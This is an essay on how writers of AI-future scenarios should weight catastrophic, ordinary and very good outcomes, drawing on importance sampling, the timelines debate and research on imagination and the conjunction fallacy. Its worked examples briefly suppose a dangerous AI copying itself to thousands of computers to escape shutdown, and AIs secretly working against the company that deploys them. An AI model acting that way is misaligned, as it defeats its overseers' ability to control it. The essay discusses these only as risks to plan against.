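Concentrating on extreme outcomes distorts the estimate. The true expected value of playing Russian roulette is about minus 167 million, but someone who imagines only death will put it at minus one billion, six times too low. An estimate's bias is its average error over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and its variance measures how much the answers scatter. One representative draw has no bias but an enormous variance, since it gives either +1 or minus one billion. One draw that is nearly always death has a large bias and almost no variance. Its typical error is larger than the representative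 draw's (about 830 million against 370 million), but it nearly always leads to the right decision, whereas the representative draw leads to the wrong one five times out of six.

### The rule and its shortcut

To find the best way to imagine outcomes, Lieder and colleagues start from an estimate's expected squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance. If a person imagines s outcomes, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s² and the variance only in proportion to 1/s. With many draws the variance is what matters, and this rule makes it as small as possible:

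q(o) ∝ p(o) · |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

Here p(o) is the real probability of outcome o, and q(o) is its share of the imagined draws. Δu(o) is how much the action changes things if o happens, and E[Δu] is the average of that over all outcomes, which is the action's expected value. ∝ means "is proportional to". An outcome therefore gets extra draws when its Δu(o) is far from the average in either direction.

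Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because it requires E[Δu], which is what the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average result of similar past decisions instead, or zero if no such average is available. With zero, the rule simplifies to p(o)·|Δu(o)|, the same weighting of probability times effect that gave the catastrophe 76% of the pages.

The shortcut can differ a lot from the exact rule. Deviations above and below an average always balance, so the exact rule gives half of the draws to outcomes above the average and half to outcomes below it. In Russian roulette, death would therefore come up in only half of the draws, and the player would need 14 draws to decline at least 99.99% of the time. That is still far fewer than 51, but the paper's result of a single draw comes from the shortcut.

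In the three-world example, where the average is 4.95, the exact rule gives these weights before scaling:

- Ordinary: 0.80 × |−1 − 4.95| = 4.76
- Disrupted: 0.15 × |5 − 4.95| = 0.0075
- Catastrophe: 0.05 × |100 − 4.95| = 4.7525

Dividing each by their sum, 9.52, gives the shares in the last row of this table. The last column shows how often a story drawn at random from the resulting collection would favour the precaution.

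| Pages in proportion to | Ordinary | Disrupted | Catastrophe | A single story favours the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 80% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Probability × effect (the shortcut) | 12.2% | 11.5% | 76.3% | 88% |
| Probability × distance from the average (the exact rule) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 50% |

The disrupted world gets almost no pages under the exact rule because the precaution's effect there, +5, happens to be nearly equal to the average of 4.95. Including it hardly changes the average, so a person who only wants to know the average learns little from it. If the effect were +15 instead, the disrupted world would get about 11% of the pages. So the rule gives no general reason to neglect moderate futures.

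The ordinary world gets half of the pages because the precaution does worse than average there, and under the exact rule the worlds where it does worse than average always share half. The catastrophe could not get more than the other half, even if the effect there were +1,000,000. A defender of concentration who relies on the exact rule can justify writing about the catastrophe ten times as often as its probability suggests, but must write just as much about the ordinary world.

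*Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) shows that the two "best" rules are each best for a different way of calculating the average. The shortcut is best when the person knows each outcome's actual probability, and the exact rule is best when they know only relative probabilities and so must divide by the sum of the weights. They might know, for example, only that an ordinary world is sixteen times as likely as a catastrophe. Scenario writing seems closer to this second case, because nobody can list all the futures and make their probabilities add up to 100%. Lieder and colleagues also divide by the sum of the weights, which is why they derive the exact rule.

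Both rules aim to make an estimate more precise, not to improve decisions directly, and the last column of the table shows that greater precision does not always lead to better decisions. A person with time for only one story would do better with the shortcut, since 88% of its stories favour the precaution, compared with half under the exact rule. Someone with time for many stories gets a more precise answer from the exact rule, which needs about a fifth as many stories as representative sampling to reach the same precision.

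Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, make the related criticism that the rule is best only when a person imagines many outcomes, although people under time pressure may imagine only one or two. They add a factor that depends on the number of imagined outcomes, which keeps extreme events over-represented but gives mundane ones more attention than Lieder and colleagues do. The size of this correction is hard to trust, because it depends on the units. For a single imagined outcome, it raises the ordinary world's share from 50% to 52%. Dividing every effect by 100 changes nothing about the decision, but the same formula then gives the ordinary world 74%. The direction of the correction is more useful, because it means that the fewer stories someone reads, the weaker the case is for leaving out ordinary ones.

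### What the weights do

Importance sampling weights each case by its true probability divided by the share of attention it received, which corrects for the difference between how often the case appears in the sample and how often it really occurs. Suppose a library follows the shortcut and has 131 stories: 16 about ordinary worlds, 15 about disrupted ones and 100 about catastrophes.

| World | Stories | Share of stories | True probability | Correcting weight | Stories × weight |
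|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 12.2% | 80% | 6.55 | 104.8 |
| Disrupted | 15 | 11.5% | 15% | 1.31 | 19.65 |
| Catastrophe | 100 | 76.3% | 5% | 0.0655 | 6.55 |

A reader who applies the weights counts each ordinary story as 6.55 stories and each catastrophe as about a fifteenth of one. Catastrophes then make up 6.55 of the weighted total of 131, or 5%. A reader who only counts stories concludes that a catastrophe has a 76% chance, and so values the precaution at about 77 when it is worth 4.95.

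Such a reader can still make the right decision. The precaution helps in 115 of the 131 stories and hurts in 16, so a simple tally correctly favours it. When stories follow the shortcut, the tally always has the same sign as the expected value, as long as the collection is big enough to reflect the shares. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people might use a similar method, in which they imagine a few events, count how often each option comes out ahead, and choose the winner. This supports the case for concentration, because readers might act well on a lopsided set of stories without working out the probabilities.

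The tally works only for the decision the library was built around. Suppose the precaution costs 10 more in every world. Its effects become −11, −5 and +90, and its expected value falls to −5.05, so the government should reject it. But it still helps in 100 of the 131 stories, a majority of more than three to one. A reader who takes 76% as the probability of catastrophe would also be misled, valuing the costlier precaution at about 67. Readers need the weights to work out how much a precaution is worth.

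Lieder and colleagues derive this kind of overestimate as a by-product of their model. They assume that people judge how common an event is from the same imagined or remembered cases they use for decisions, and that the weights people give these cases only partly correct for the excess of extreme ones. The model predicts that people will overestimate an event's frequency by a larger proportion the more extreme the event is, and that the error will shrink as they consider more cases.

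The paper's experiment tested this on 100 people recruited online, of whom 22 failed attention checks. Participants estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015 and rated how extreme each event was. They tended to overestimate the more extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. An earlier version of the experiment, in Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, found a similar correlation, 0.53, but a factor of 972 for murder. The link between extremity and overestimation is therefore more dependable than the size of the overestimates.

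Most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. Lieder and colleagues therefore turned to experiments by Madan and colleagues, in which participants repeatedly chose between doors that gave or took points. Extreme and neutral results came up equally often, but participants still judged the extreme ones more frequent, so rarity can't fully explain the overestimation. But these were simple games with known payoffs, and they don't show how strongly a written scenario affects its readers.

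### When the writer and the reader are different people

The comparison with importance sampling suggests that a set of scenarios can be useful without covering each future in proportion to its probability. If catastrophes take up a larger share of the scenarios than their probability would warrant, that alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

But in the model of Lieder and colleagues, one mind chooses what to imagine and applies the weights. With published scenarios, the writer chooses and the reader has to do the weighting. A reader of the 131 stories can't work out the weight of 0.0655 from them, because it depends on the 5% probability, which they don't include. Readers also rarely know what share of all scenarios describes catastrophes, which they need to calculate a weight even if they have their own probability.

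Writers can help by stating probabilities alongside the story, as *AI 2027* partly did with its median dates. Without them, a reader might treat the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios as equally likely, which the Centre never claimed. Small changes in wording can also help. Hanson told AI Impacts that warning people a pipe in a power plant could break is quite different from saying it will, because a speaker who says it will break loses credibility each time the pipe holds.

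The writer and reader of a scenario don't have to agree about its probability. Hesterberg notes that importance sampling is especially valuable for studying more than one distribution, because the same simulated cases can be reweighted for each. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore read the same collection of scenarios, apply their own probabilities of an intelligence explosion, and each get an answer consistent with their beliefs. Separating the stories from the probabilities has this advantage only for readers who have probabilities to apply.

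Weights don't help someone who reads only one story. If the reader divides by the sum of the weights, as the model does, the story's weight cancels out and whatever happens in it gets a probability of 100%. If that story is picked at random from the 131, the reader will on average give the catastrophe a probability of 76%. With two stories and the correct weights, the average falls to about 59%, and it approaches 5% only as the reader reads many more. Most people who have read *AI 2027* have probably not read a dozen other scenarios to weigh it against.

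Weighting also can't correct for a world that nobody has written about. Llorente and Martino state the condition that every outcome with some real probability must have some chance of appearing in the sample. If the library has no stories about the ordinary world, a reader who weights the rest correctly will give the disrupted world 75% and the catastrophe 25%. Both figures are five times the true probability, because the ordinary world's 80% has been divided between them. The condition applies to the whole collection, so no single scenario has to cover every world.

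Concentration can also improve the answer to one question while making the answer to another much worse. In Hesterberg's example, which uses the normal distribution (the bell curve), moving the sample out to the tail makes the variance of an estimate of the tail's probability 37 times smaller but the variance of an estimate of the mean 1,433 times larger. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also lead to infinite variance.

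Scenarios usually inform more than one decision. Suppose the same government is also considering a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. The programme is worth +3 in the ordinary world, +20 in the disrupted world and nothing in the catastrophe. For that decision alone, the shortcut gives about 44% of the pages to the ordinary world, 56% to the disrupted one and none to the catastrophe. Llorente and Martino give a rule for estimating several quantities from one sample. Applied here, it makes each world's share of the pages proportional to its probability times the square root of the sum of its squared effects. When the retraining programme is considered alongside the precaution, the catastrophe's share falls from 76% to 47%, and the disrupted world's rises from 11% to 29%.

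Nobody can know all the decisions that readers will face, so a safer method is to keep part of the sample representative. Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture and generally makes the representative part between 10% and 50% of the sample. If the rest follows the shortcut, the catastrophe gets 69% of the pages when the representative part is 10%, and 41% when it is 50%. At 50%, no story has a weight above 2, and the variance of any weighted average is (in large samples) at most twice that of representative sampling. However, the collection loses some of its advantage on the question for which the extreme stories were most useful.

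A scenario author also has to guess how much the precaution would help in a catastrophe, whereas a statistician's computer calculates the value of each case it samples. The +100 in the example is such a guess. If the true effect were +10, the shortcut would give the catastrophe about 24% of the pages instead of 76%. If the precaution did nothing in a catastrophe, the shortcut would give that world no pages, and the government would be slightly better off without the precaution.

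## Are the most extreme futures the ones where choices matter most?

A choice doesn't always make a large difference in an extreme future. Suppose the dangerous AI in the three-world example copies itself to thousands of ordinary computers before anyone notices. A system for shutting down data centres would then come too late. The catastrophe would be as deadly as before, but the precaution's effect in that world would fall from +100 to +2.

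| World | Probability | Effect of the precaution | Probability × effect | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | −1 | −0.80 | 48.5% |
| Disrupted | 15% | +5 | +0.75 | 45.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | +2 | +0.10 | 6.1% |
| Total | 100% | | +0.05 | |

The catastrophe's share of the pages falls from 76% to about 6%, close to its probability. The disrupted world, which is much less dramatic, should now get more than seven times as many pages. Anyone who wants extra scenarios about a catastrophe therefore has to name something people could do about it.

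Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow the development of the most capable models, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Unlike the shutdown system, which makes a catastrophe less bad, a pause makes one less likely. Its benefit is the drop in probability times the difference in value between the catastrophe and whatever happens instead. If that difference is 1,000, cutting the chance from 5% to 4% is worth 10, and the pause is worthwhile if its downsides average less than 10.

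### Where the choices are in a story

Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI has visibly taken over from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. The second date could come well before the first. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes in late 2027, and in the race ending the AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030. If pages should go where choices matter, the valuable ones describe the months before the vote. Much of what makes the story extreme happens afterwards, when the people in it have little left to decide. (The later pages do show what is at stake, which may be why anyone reads the earlier ones.)

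Extra effort can also achieve little when the situation is already nearly hopeless or nearly safe. A simple model is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which a little more effort changes the probability of success, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 5% or 95%, so the same effort does about five times as much good in a world with an even chance of survival as in one where the chance is 5% or 95%. On this model, someone who thinks humanity will probably fail should focus mostly on the less dire futures, where it still has a chance, and someone who thinks humanity will probably be fine should focus mostly on the unusually dangerous ones.

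How much choices matter also depends on who is making them. A national government might be able to order data centres to shut down. A town council can't, but it can keep backups in case of ransomware, so it may have more decisions to make in a scenario like Plateau than in *AI 2027*.

### The argument over early dates

People who work on AI risk have argued most carefully about leverage when debating timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. Most forecasters used to treat AI reaching that level within two or three years as a tail outcome. The debate is over whether to plan for early arrival more than its probability warrants.

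The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. The paper was published in March 2026 by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. By "transformative", Ord roughly meant AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He compared a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

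Ord wanted governments, academics and civil society to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, which means preparing for it more than its probability would suggest. But he thought that people already working on AI risk hedged strongly, and that some of them might in effect be betting on an early date. They could then neglect projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduced the book's expected value by only 20%.

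He also pointed out that a later arrival would happen in a different world. By 2035 the leading companies might have collapsed, China might make the best chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. A plan built around today's companies and politicians could be useless by then.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave several reasons. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them counts for more. It is also easier to aim work at the near future, because less will have changed. Early arrival is more dangerous, and he thought most kinds of work do more good in riskier worlds. Finally, people may think better about a concrete, near-term situation. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival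 would be if AI came early.

If a scenario about 2027 also helps people prepare for 2035, its author loses little by being wrong about the date. This seems right for some kinds of work. A method for catching a deceptive AI, for example, is useful whenever the AI arrives. But a commenter objected that focusing on early dates can do harm if those dates are wrong, because AI companies justify racing ahead by saying that powerful AI is coming soon anyway.

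A related argument is that work for later worlds can be put off, unlike work for early ones. That is true of a memo that an expert could write in a month, but a student who needs ten years to become senior enough to advise a president in 2035 has to start by 2025.

### Why later dates might offer more

The most detailed case against the focus on early dates came from Mia Taylor and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each one is. They separated two ways to improve the long-term future:

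- Takeover impact = reduction in the risk of an AI takeover × value of the future if no takeover happens
- Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of a future without a takeover × probability of avoiding a takeover

Both are products of two factors, so a large effect on one can matter little if the other is small. For example, preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes permanent control. The argument for early dates is mainly about how much people can reduce the risk of takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think it neglects what happens after a takeover is prevented.

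To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, they multiplied several probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. They left out one more factor, which they assumed was the same for all three dates. The table gives Taylor's estimates and both authors' totals.

| Condition for a near-best future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
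| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough power for people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| No serious failure to reflect on those values or reconcile them with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| MacAskill's product | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(The published note gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, but her figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16. The order of the three dates is the same either way.)

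Taylor's estimates are several times MacAskill's, mostly because MacAskill gives only a 14% to 20% chance that good enough values will have power. But a factor that lowers the estimates for all three dates by the same proportion doesn't affect the comparison between them. Taylor values avoiding a takeover 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill values it about 54% more. On these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in a 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world.

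The middle date does best because early and late automation carry different dangers. If automation comes early, progress afterwards is likely to be faster, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If it comes late, China is more likely to lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is more likely there than in the United States.

Taylor and MacAskill also expect resources to grow. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk, has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so each extra researcher might matter less.

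They conclude that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most influence over takeover risk in worlds where advanced AI arrives early. Funders may do better to aim nearer 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in two years. People who want to improve futures without a takeover should tentatively aim for 2045, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to benefit. So even if they agreed on the probabilities, an author writing for safety engineers and one writing about how to prevent coups might have good reason to choose different dates.

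The numbers are very uncertain. The authors call their work a rough research note and say that "creating these estimates on a different day" could easily have changed which date came out highest. Their more dependable point is that the value of avoiding a disaster depends on what happens instead.

### Adjusting a distribution for leverage

DIAL (Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage) is a calculation that turns arguments like Greenblatt's into percentages. It starts with the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Greenblatt roughly estimated that only 15% of these decisions will come before 2029, even though he gave a 25% chance to full automation of AI research by September 2028. His estimate is low because some of the most important decisions, such as how to use very capable AI, may come after such AI exists.

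DIAL then multiplies each share by how much a given amount of work would achieve in that period. The multiplier is 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and one-third for later years.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
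| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The adjusted shares are the products divided by their sum, 1.03. Worlds with less than a sixth of the important decisions end up with 44% of the weight. That figure isn't the probability that anything will happen before 2029, and a writer who used it to plan a collection of stories would need to tell readers so.

The evidence for the multipliers is weak. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the calculation's author acknowledges that they may be completely wrong. If the first multiplier were 1.5, the early period would get 28% instead of 44%. Someone persuaded by the case for trajectory work might instead use one-third for the early period and 3 for the late one, which would give the early period 3%.

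The shares of important decisions are also uncertain. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could easily change them.

A decision can be clear even when the percentages are uncertain. The calculation comes with the example of a person considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028, which would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 but keep them out of work until then. Counting important decisions alone, the degree is slightly better, at (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without it. With the leverage multipliers, the degree still gives 63, but starting work immediately gives 45 + 25 + 20 = 90. The person should skip the degree whenever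 the early multiplier is above 1.2, so they don't need to know whether it is 3. Dividing a library of scenarios between periods is harder, because each change in the multiplier changes the best split.

### What the evidence of November changed

METR's report that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and the forecasts that followed, most clearly weakened the argument that early arrival is neglected. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of the defence trade publication Defense One on 19 November that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Officials had begun to hear the same thing before METR's report. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Another story about a fast takeoff in 2027 therefore probably adds less than *AI 2027* did in April 2025.

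Attention to a problem doesn't always lead to progress, however. Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Writers who can describe such a plan in detail may still make a big difference.

The November evidence also casts doubt on the numbers behind Ord's advice about slow projects. Someone who now gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should halve the expected value of Ord's book, rather than reduce it by a fifth as he did. A book several times better than its author's next-best project would still be worth writing. If anything, his case for a broad distribution of dates is now stronger, because METR's result surprised even the forecasters who expected the fastest progress. People whose models were that far off have reason to widen their range of dates as well as move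 it earlier.

In the DIAL calculation, a higher probability of early arrival raises the early period's adjusted share, while a loss of neglectedness lowers it. Suppose the early period's share of important decisions doubles to 30%, and the other shares shrink in proportion. With a multiplier of 3, the early period's adjusted share rises from 44% to 65%. But if the period also becomes less neglected and its multiplier falls to 1.5, the adjusted share is only 48%. Evidence that a future is more likely can therefore leave the case for giving it extra attention almost unchanged, once other people have seen the evidence too.

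Greenblatt's point about aiming at the near future is more convincing, because 2027 is only weeks away and its companies, politicians and methods are mostly known. But there is very little time left to use that knowledge. An essay published this winter could influence decisions in 2027, but a new research field would develop too late to do so.

The claim that early arrival is riskier depends partly on how fast progress would be after AI automates research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who works at Forethought, applied METR's evidence to the loop by which AI might improve itself. In this loop, more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Davidson thought the evidence greatly strengthened the case that more capable AI would supply more labour. He learned little from it about whether labour could keep raising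 total effort, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which he called "far from inevitable". Even these updates depend on reading the report correctly, and METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

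Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of leverage are largely unaffected, because they left aside the probability of each date. But anyone who multiplies leverage by probability will now get a different answer. If work aimed at 2035 has 1.5 times the leverage of work aimed at 2027, it is the better choice only as long as 2027 is less than 1.5 times as likely as 2035.

### Very good futures are extreme too

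The argument for concentrating on extreme outcomes applies to very good outcomes as much as to catastrophes. It depends on the size of a choice's effect, and securing an enormous benefit has as large an effect as preventing an equal harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes abundance in its list of grand challenges, alongside AI takeover and highly destructive technologies.

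Leaving out very good futures can also distort a decision about a catastrophe. Suppose the ordinary world has a 75% chance rather than 80%, and the other 5% goes to a flourishing world where AI is about to end several major diseases. In that world, a false alarm triggers the shutdown system and delays the cures for years, an effect of −100.

| World | Probability | Effect of the precaution | Probability × effect |
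|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | −1 | −0.75 |
| Disrupted | 15% | +5 | +0.75 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | +100 | +5.00 |
| Flourishing | 5% | −100 | −5.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00 |

The precaution now has no net value. A government whose scenarios left out the flourishing world would value the precaution at +5, so that world should get as many pages as the catastrophe.

A defender of catastrophe scenarios can reply that the −100 is too large. People who wait ten years for a cure lose a great deal, but their descendants still get it, while nobody recovers from extinction. Good outcomes may also need less help, since companies have a strong incentive to sell a cure. If so, choices make less difference in very good futures, and writing fewer scenarios about them is reasonable.

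That reply is weaker for people who care about how good the long-term future will be. By MacAskill's figures, even a world that avoids a takeover has at most about a 7% chance of ending up near the best it could be. Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% (an invented number). Removing that risk would multiply the overall chance of a near-best future by 1/0.7, a 43% increase. Doubling the 7% would double it, a 100% increase. Nobody knows how to do either, but the comparison gives writers a reason to describe what a very good outcome would require and who might prevent it. The AI Futures Project has done some of this. Lifland and colleagues refer readers to its second scenario, AI 2040, for the international agreement they would like to see.

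### Doubtful probabilities and huge stakes

All these calculations multiply a guess about probability by a guess about stakes. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that such numbers make speculation look like measurement. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but argue that governments have to set priorities and that nobody expects them to spend much on, for example, a possible alien invasion.

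Small probabilities are hard to estimate from past events. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. If it has a 0.1% chance, the figure is 97%. Thirty years without a disaster are therefore little help in distinguishing between two risks that differ by a factor of ten. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

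Errors in small probabilities matter more as the claimed stakes grow. In the original three-world example, suppose any probability removed from the catastrophe goes to the ordinary world. The precaution then breaks even when the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance. If somebody raises the precaution's effect in the catastrophe from +100 to +1,000,000, the break-even chance falls to one in ten million, and no evidence could show whether the true chance is above or below that.

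Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to return with $100 trillion. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he is telling the truth, the expected payout is $100, so a person who maximizes expected value should hand over the money. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more. Most people conclude that the argument is flawed, though philosophers disagree about how.

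Pascal's mugging is a poor comparison for AI if the probabilities are as high as the forecasts of 2026 suggest. Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of takeover within a year may be wrong, but it is far higher than one in a trillion. The chance that one person's work prevents the takeover is much smaller than 10%, but Greenblatt points out that people don't usually dismiss such chances as muggings. They vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he thinks most would enter a lottery with a 1-in-20,000 chance of winning if it paid out more than it took in.

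Ignoring a risk also implies an estimate of its probability. A government that rejects the precaution in the three-world example acts as if the catastrophe had less than a 0.1% chance, even if nobody writes that down. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let others track whose predictions about AI turn out to be accurate. This works for forecasts about the speed of progress, which people can check within months, but it can't do much for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would survive to check one that came true.

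Such checks show that unreliable forecasts can be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to treat every uncertain forecast about AI as an exaggeration, though it doesn't show that catastrophe is more likely than people think.

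Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against hackers would pass that test, but the shutdown system would narrowly fail it because its total without the catastrophe is −0.10. Their rule therefore rules out precautions that cause a small loss in most futures but prevent a large one in another.

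The next table shows what happens to the original example as the probability of catastrophe falls.

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of the precaution | Catastrophe's share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.95 | 76% |
| 0.5% | +0.41 | 24% |
| 0.1% | about 0 | 6% |
| 0.01% | −0.09 | 0.6% |

The precaution is worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 0.5%, so an official can approve it without knowing which figure is right. But an editor with the same doubt can't tell whether catastrophes should fill three-quarters of a scenario collection or one-quarter.

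## Does reading an extreme scenario change what people think is likely?

People who imagine an event tend to think it more likely afterwards. This is the main reason to expect that reading *AI 2027* raises people's estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is. Experiments with texts about AI provide weak evidence of such an increase, and several found no clear change. Some readers start with estimates that are too low, so a higher estimate isn't necessarily less accurate.

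### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining the season did not similarly affect predictions of the team's record.

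Some students also had to explain how the imagined result came about, which made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Both experiments compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of two stories, and one story alone would probably have a smaller effect.

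Imagining can also change what people do. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second.

The effect reverses when the event is hard to picture. In a 1985 study, students who imagined catching an illness with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, reprinted 2012). Students who struggled to imagine symptoms such as an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to catch the illness.

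Most people find an AI takeover hard to picture. Someone who can't work out how a computer program could overpower an army may conclude that a takeover can't happen. *AI 2027* gives that reader a step-by-step explanation. If ease of imagining has the same effect here as it did with the illness, the story should raise the reader's estimate of how likely a takeover is, whether or not the explanation is good.

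Other studies have found similar effects. Sherman and colleagues list six earlier ones, including Carroll's, in which people who imagined or explained an outcome came to think it more likely. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors weighed a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

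Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2022), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, found that repeatedly imagining a future event increased belief in it only if the event was uncertain. Their first experiment had only 32 participants, but the result makes sense, because people who are already sure of an event, such as breakfast tomorrow, can't become much surer by imagining it. The future of AI is very uncertain, so there is plenty of room for a scenario to change what people believe about it.

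### Why detail is persuasive

Each detail an author adds to a story makes it less probable, but can make it feel more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. People commit it when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. They gave the forecasters a similar question about oil, and asked 245 Canadian students about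 a flood.

| Event | Added cause | Event alone | Event with its cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

(The percentages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

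Their explanation is that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. The answer is fairly high, which raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. A takeover may seem quite likely once a company has handed its research to AIs that secretly work against it, and the reader may forget to allow for the chance that no company ever does.

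At least one group of forecasters was wrong, but their answers don't show which. Those who read about Poland may have guessed too high. But the others may not have thought of Poland at all, in which case 0.14% was too low and the longer question gave its readers useful information. Tversky and Kahneman write that people overestimate events that fit a good story, underestimate events that don't, or do both.

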